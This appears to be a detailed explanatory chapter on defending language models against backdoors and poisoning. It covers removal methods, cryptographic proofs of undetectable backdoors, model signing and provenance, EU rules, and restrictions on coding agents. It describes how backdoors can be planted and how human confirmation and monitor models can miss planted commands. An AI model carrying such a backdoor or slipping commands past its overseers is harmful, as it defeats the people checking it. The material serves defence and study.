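Das and colleagues compared X-GRAAD with five other defences on BadPre, the task-agnostic attack that makes a text's vectors uninformative when the text contains a trigger. They poisoned BERT by continuing its pre-training, fine-tuned it on SST-2's short film reviews, and then applied each defence.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
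| Plain fine-tuning | Trains the model on clean reviews | 99.1% | 94.0% |
| MEFT | Trains the model towards uncertain answers, then fine-tunes it | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| RAP | Alters inputs slightly and checks how the prediction reacts | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| PURE | Removes some attention heads, then fine-tunes | 76.0% | 93.2% |
| ONION | Deletes words that don't fit | 20.8% | 93.0% |
| X-GRAAD | Garbles words with unusual influence | 0.3% | 92.2% |

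The researchers chose this test for their own method, and one of them, Kangjie Chen, also led the work on BadPre. The test covers one model and one dataset, and its triggers are short, rare words, which suit both ONION and X-GRAAD. The 0.3 percent is surprisingly low, because a classifier with 92.2 percent accuracy gets 7.8 percent of ordinary reviews wrong and would be expected to get a few percent of the repaired reviews wrong too. Either nearly all its remaining mistakes go in the other direction, or the measure leaves out ordinary mistakes.

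The ranking of the defenses changes with the model and the data. Das and colleagues also tested three other attacks on two later encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with three datasets. X-GRAAD did best in 11 of these 18 combinations. On news articles, one attack against DeBERTa succeeded 48.5 percent of the time with X-GRAAD and 3.9 percent with ONION. When ONION was used on RoBERTa, the attacks succeeded at least 99 percent of the time on film reviews from SST-2 but less than 4 percent of the time on news articles.

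The defences that only change inputs are much faster to set up. In a separate timing test on the same reviews, X-GRAAD took under a minute and ONION about two, compared with 17 minutes for plain fine-tuning and about 27 for PURE. But X-GRAAD and ONION leave the backdoor in the model, so the trigger works again if the shop passes the classifier on without the filter.

### Removing a backdoor from the weights

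Plain fine-tuning can remove a backdoor if there is enough clean data. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that the triggers of one task-agnostic attack became much less effective once the victim had more than 32,000 training examples, but the shop has only 20,000. A defender with less data, or a more persistent backdoor, needs a method that changes the weights more than plain fine-tuning does.

One option is to mix the suspect weights with those of a clean pre-trained model and then fine-tune the result:

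$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

The earlier classifier with two weights shows why this can work. After fine-tuning, its sentiment weight was 5.2 and its trigger weight was 8, and it assigned a complaint with the trigger a 94 percent probability of being positive. Suppose the clean base model has weights of 1 and 0. Averaging the two models' weights gives 3.1 and 4, which lowers the probability to 71 percent. If the shop then fine-tunes on clean reviews until the sentiment weight is back at 5.2, the probability falls to 23 percent, because the trigger weight stays at 4.

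This requires a clean version of the same base model. If the publisher's original release is itself suspect, a clean version may not exist, and the weights of a separately trained model don't correspond one to one with those of the suspect model. The shop also has to choose $\lambda$ even though it can't measure the backdoor. Halving a trigger weight of 16 would leave it at 8, and the attack would be as strong as before. A larger $\lambda$ would remove more of the backdoor but also more of what the classifier learned about reviews. According to Das and colleagues, MEFT also mixes weights. Against BadPre, its clean accuracy was half a point below that of plain fine-tuning, but the attack still nearly always worked.

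Pruning removes parts of the model. Fine-pruning runs clean inputs through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive and fine-tunes the rest, on the theory that the inactive neurons may respond to a trigger. This theory fits some backdoors well, such as those that *Lazare, veni foras* creates by editing dormant neurons. PURE applies a similar idea to attention heads, the units that control how tokens draw on one another, and removes those whose attention to the classification token varies least across clean texts.

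Pruning lowers accuracy more in some models than in others. On IMDb's long film reviews, BERT's clean accuracy was 87.5 percent with PURE and 88.6 percent with plain fine-tuning. The gap was larger for ALBERT, a smaller encoder, at 84.0 percent against 88.1. PURE's effectiveness also varied by attack. With RoBERTa on news articles, it reduced the success rate of Kurita and colleagues' attack to 9.6 percent, but an attack using ordinary poisoned examples still succeeded 99.2 percent of the time.

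A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only judge which parts of the model look unnecessary on clean data. Pruning on that basis will keep a neuron that serves both the backdoor and ordinary reviews, and may remove one that handles a rare but useful case, such as sarcasm. Even a part that reacts to the trigger may be the wrong one to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language when they receive a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features, which carry information from layer to layer, suppressed the switch.

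The most direct method is to fine-tune on data that contradicts the backdoor, such as complaints that contain the trigger word and are correctly labeled "negative". In the two-weight classifier, a small share of such reviews weakened the backdoor much faster. If the trigger is known, this should reduce accuracy very little, because the added reviews are correctly labeled and otherwise ordinary. Retraining can still lower accuracy, though. On IMDb, the fine-tuned BERT classifiers had about 89 percent clean accuracy, compared with about 93 percent when Das and colleagues left the weights unchanged and filtered the inputs with ONION.

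If the trigger is unknown, the defender has to reconstruct it first. An approximate version may be enough, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that other words could also activate the backdoors it studied, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) describes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to state its own trigger, which can then guide the repair. But a wrong reconstruction may leave the real trigger working and can make it harder to find, as may have happened with adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*.

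A defence that works in one of these tests may not work elsewhere. In experiments for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage, such as before or after fine-tuning, rarely stopped attacks made at another. The results also depended on the model's design and on whether it had already been through safety training.

### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

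Better detectors can't solve the whole problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their two main results cover different models and different observers.

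| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed, using either cosine or ReLU units |
| What the observer has | Unlimited choice of inputs, within an efficient running time, and the model's outputs | The complete weights and the training data |
| What the observer can't do | Find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
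| Assumption | Digital signatures are secure, which follows if one-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine), or the planted clique problem is hard (ReLU) |

The black-box result uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of a loan amount, as a possible signature. A checker built into the model changes the output when the signature is valid. For example, if one pattern in $2^{128}$ is valid, testing a trillion random inputs will almost certainly not find one that works. Seeing one valid input doesn't help anyone make another. However, Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the checker, so someone who reads the weights might recognise it.

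The white-box result hides the backdoor from such a reader too. In the cosine version, the network computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and only the $w_i$ come from training. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but has a secret structure. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every term by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, all the terms change sign, and so does the label. Everything else about the training is honest. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

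This second result doesn't cover BERT or chatbots, because training changes all their layers. Neither result means that the backdoors in earlier sections are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoned data are likely to leave traces that statistical methods can find. But a shop that receives a model from an untrusted publisher can't treat a clean scan as proof that the model has no backdoor. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be removed either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient steps never change it. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors can also have this property.

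### Removal without detection, and other replies

Because backdoors can be impossible to detect, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* whether a defender could remove a backdoor without finding it. They compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, a user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it to add the two results. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for $x$ and $y$ gains nothing, because the program receives random-looking inputs instead. All three steps are correct with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61 percent. Repeating this 101 times with a new $u$ each time and taking the most common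 answer reduces the chance of error to about 1 percent.

The same idea works for a model when the true label for one input can be computed from the true labels of random other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for labels close to a linear or polynomial function, where the defender corrects one prediction at a time. For labels close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a whole clean model. The proofs rely only on assumptions about the suspect model that the defender can check. But there is no known way to compute one review's sentiment from the sentiments of random others, so the method doesn't yet apply to the shop's classifier.

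The 2022 paper proposed a simpler remedy, averaging the model's predictions over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive, against an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can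 work out what it does.

In these results the attacker chooses the model's function or tampers with its random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, as with the shop's contractor. If training can teach a model to recognise the attacker's triggers from labelled examples, then a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a trigger detector. The detector makes the same kinds of errors as the backdoor, at the same rates. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule too complicated to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

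Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the detectors reached 85 to 93 percent. When the rule depended on all the positions in a complicated way, the models and the detectors both stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. The detectors also did about as well as the models on three published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics.

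This argument doesn't cover a publisher who edits weights directly. It also assumes the defender has inputs already labeled as triggered or not, which in practice might come from deliberate attacks on the model or from an incident investigation. Kaneko also tried generating these examples with PICCOLO, using triggers that required several words to appear together. With one or two words, the detectors needed no more examples than when the labels came from the attacker's own rule. With three to eight words, they generally needed about three times as many, and with ten, most of them failed even with 10,000 examples.

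## Verifying origins and limiting what a model may do

An organization that downloads a base model can't prove that the model has no backdoor, because even a good scan may miss one. Even without finding a backdoor, the organization can check where the model and its training data came from and limit the harm that a bad output does.

### Snapshots, hashes and records of origin

Suppose the shop has checked its 20,000 labelled reviews and wants to train on exactly those. It saves a fixed copy, or snapshot, and computes the snapshot's hash. Before each training run it computes the hash again. If somebody has changed even one label, the hashes differ and the shop can call off the run. The shop has to keep the original hash where people who edit the reviews can't reach it.

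This doesn't help if a contractor poisoned 100 reviews before the shop took the snapshot. A record of who supplied what is more useful in that case. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that organisations sign their original data, that each person sign the changes they make, and that both be recorded in a log nobody can rewrite. A shop that found one bad label could then look up everything else the same contractor had labelled.

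Text from a web crawl is harder to verify, because a newly crawled page has no approved earlier version to compare it with. For such data, NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. A developer might accept a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. Some groups, such as the Pravda network, already do. The rule would also discard much honest material that appears in only one place. The guidance advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now, but few language model developers could follow that advice, because so much of their text comes from Common Crawl.

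Adding clean data is a doubtful defense against backdoors. The NSA also suggests this, to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model forgets them, but Souly and colleagues found that clean data mixed in with the poison does little to stop a model learning a backdoor. The advice makes more sense for beliefs planted by poisoning.

### A signed release, step by step

Suppose a laboratory publishes an encoder as a folder of three files, containing the weights, the vocabulary and the settings. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a common format for signing such a folder, OpenSSF Model Signing. In outline, the process works like this:

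1. The laboratory's software computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a short document.
2. The software signs the list with a private key. *Sentry* (2025) explains that signing tools sign a short hash instead of the full content, so the size of the model hardly matters at this step. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
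3. If the laboratory uses Sigstore, a popular signing system, the key is temporary and belongs to the account with which the laboratory signed in. A public log records the signature, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes.
4. The shop downloads the folder, computes the hashes itself and compares them with the list. It then checks the signature and confirms that the account is the laboratory's.

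The fourth step fails if somebody has replaced the weights on the download site or made a much smaller change to them, such as the edit of fewer than ten neurons that Microsoft described. But if an employee makes that edit before the laboratory signs the release, the altered model will have a valid signature.

| What the shop would like to know | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|
| The files came from the laboratory | Whoever signed them controlled the laboratory's account |
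| Nobody has changed them since | True for every file that the signature covers |
| Nobody altered the weights before signing | Nothing |
| The training data contained no poison | Nothing |
| The shop's fine-tuned classifier is the same one it tested | Nothing, because fine-tuning changes the weights; the shop has to sign its own version |

The second row depends on what the publisher signed. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out settings and the templates that arrange a user's message before the model reads it. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour by editing a template, without altering any signed file. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent this, but publishers on open model sites rarely do so.

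A publisher can also sign a record of how it made the model. For ordinary software, the SLSA framework defines records that list the builder, the instructions, the settings and the hashes of all the components. The shop could write a similar record for its classifier, including the hashes of the base model and the reviews. If somebody later found a backdoor in the base model, the record would show that the classifier was built on it.

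However, a signed record is only the publisher's claim. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that no efficient method yet ties a record of training data cryptographically to the resulting model. A customer who doubted the shop's record would have to repeat the training, and small differences in hardware or software could produce different weights even if the record were accurate.

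### How much of this happens in practice

Some large publishers sign their models, but a signature protects users only if someone checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, though *Cold-Start Model Delivery* found that users still have to check signatures by hand when they download a model. Red Hat ships a tool that automatically checks signatures before a model starts, for workloads that the operator has marked.

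Many people also run a file that the original developer never signed. To run a model on a home computer, they usually download a quantized copy, which might store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. The copy usually comes from a third party, who can sign it. The signature proves only who made the copy, so a dishonest maker can sign one that contains a backdoor.

In principle, a user could check a converted model by repeating the conversion from the signed weights and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models. The source material was available for 148, but none of the 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce the file exactly. GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler and processor type, which can affect rounding.

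This is a gap in record-keeping more than a technical limit. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details and could then reproduce seven of eight quantized files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. A single compiler setting gave identical results across the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 percent. High rates of reproduction are achievable for ordinary software, as testers can reproduce over 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system.

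Even an exact match proves only that the copy came from the signed weights. If those weights contain a backdoor, the copy probably does too. Vassilev and colleagues also cite research in which a model looked harmless at full precision but became harmful after ordinary quantization. Whoever quantized such a model would have done nothing wrong, and both the signature check and the repeated conversion would succeed.

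Inventories of components have similar gaps. An AI bill of materials lists a model's parts and where they came from, so that a company can check whether it uses a dataset or base model reported as faulty. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined inventories generated from Hugging Face pages. The required fields, which contain the basic structure for identifying a model, were always complete, but the fields for the publisher's documentation were only 19.5 percent complete on average. A company could therefore list the models it uses but often not what went into them. Even a complete inventory could be wrong, since it repeats what the publisher wrote.

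### What official texts ask for

In their 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of web training data post hashes and that downloaders check them. They also recommend filtering, but warn that poison may be very difficult to find in a large corpus. They note that organisations may not be able to inspect a model's weights as they can inspect open-source code, and advise them to treat a model as an untrusted component. For the shop, this could mean that someone must read a review before its "positive" label can lead to a payment or a published quotation.

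The guidance from NSA and its partners is also a set of recommendations, mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, including US government agencies and defence companies. It recommends that they consider requiring anyone who supplies a dataset or base model to certify formally that it contains no *known* compromised data. A developer who has never looked for poison could truthfully sign such a certificate. The guidance also calls for suppliers to provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which would be more informative to a buyer. It describes filtering web-scale data as still a "best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method.

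The EU's AI Act requires protection against data and model poisoning only for high-risk systems. The measures must suit each system's risks and context, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Sorting product reviews isn't among them, but if a recruiter fine-tuned the same base model to rank applicants, the recruiter's system would have to meet the requirement.

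As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

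A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models. It has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Article 15 isn't part of that chapter, so the developer of a base model and a company that builds a high-risk product on it have different duties. The company will have to guard against poisoning in the base model, which the developer is in a much better position to find.

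The company may be able to comply without securing the model itself. The Commission's research centre, the JRC (2023), studied the draft Act and concluded that measures elsewhere in a system could make up for the limits of current methods for protecting models. It added that this wouldn't always be possible, and that some high-risk systems might be unable to comply.

### Limiting what an agent can do

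Restrictions outside the model are especially useful for agents, because a backdoor in an agent usually has to lead to an action before it does harm. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* shows that poisoned web text can make a finished agent issue an attacker's command, and argues that screening actions is more practical than relying on clean data. A data filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, since a small number can be enough to create a backdoor. A check on commands can work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger or how the backdoor got in.

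Suppose the shop uses a coding agent to maintain its website. It could restrict the agent in several ways, each with a cost.

| Restriction | What it prevents if a backdoor fires | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions: the agent can edit the website's code but has no passwords or customer data | Theft of that data, and changes to other systems | Damage to the code | A person has to do any work that needs the other systems |
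| Isolated execution: commands run in a separate virtual machine without internet access | Running a program from outside, sending data out, or damaging the rest of the computer | Faulty code that leaves with the finished work | The agent can't install new software or look anything up |
| An allow-list: only approved commands run | Unexpected commands | Misuse of an approved command | The agent stops whenever a task needs something new |
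| Human confirmation: a person approves risky commands | Commands the person recognises as wrong | Commands that look reasonable | Delays and the person's time |

The first two restrictions don't require anyone to recognise a bad command, if the shop sets them up correctly. An allow-list is easier to get wrong. For example, an allowed program that runs the website's tests may also run whatever code the agent has just written. The shop would do better to combine the list with isolated execution.

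Human confirmation works only if people have time to read each command before approving it. If the agent issues 200 commands a day and each check takes 15 seconds, checking them all takes 50 minutes, and the person will probably start approving them without reading. Checking only the ten riskiest takes two and a half minutes, but somebody has to decide in advance which commands are risky, and they may leave out the planted one.

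The response to a suspicious command matters too. Suppose the person catches 95 percent of harmful commands, and the backdoor makes the agent issue 32 of them over several months. If the person rejects each one they notice and lets the agent carry on, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%.$$

If a reviewer shuts the agent down the first time they catch a harmful command, one gets through only if they miss the first, which has a 5 percent chance. This assumes that each command is equally easy to spot. In the terminal-agent experiment, the trigger of the most successful backdoor was an ordinary detail in the user's request, so the request would not look suspicious. If the task normally involves downloading and installing software, the reviewer might approve the planted command every time.

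A second model can screen commands faster than a person and without getting tired. However, Vassilev and colleagues warn that a monitoring model may fail in the same cases as the model it checks. The risk is greatest if both were built on the same poisoned base model, so the shop should choose a monitor from a different family, ideally one trained on different data.

They also suggest dividing the work between models with different permissions. One model could read web pages and other untrusted text but not run commands. It would pass its findings to a second model that can run them, using a fixed form that accepts only a price or a date, for example. A trigger hidden on a web page would then have little chance of reaching the second model. However, the second model couldn't use anything that doesn't fit the form, such as an explanation of how to fix an error. The arrangement also doesn't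 protect against a trigger that is an ordinary part of the user's own request, because the second model has to read that request to do its job.
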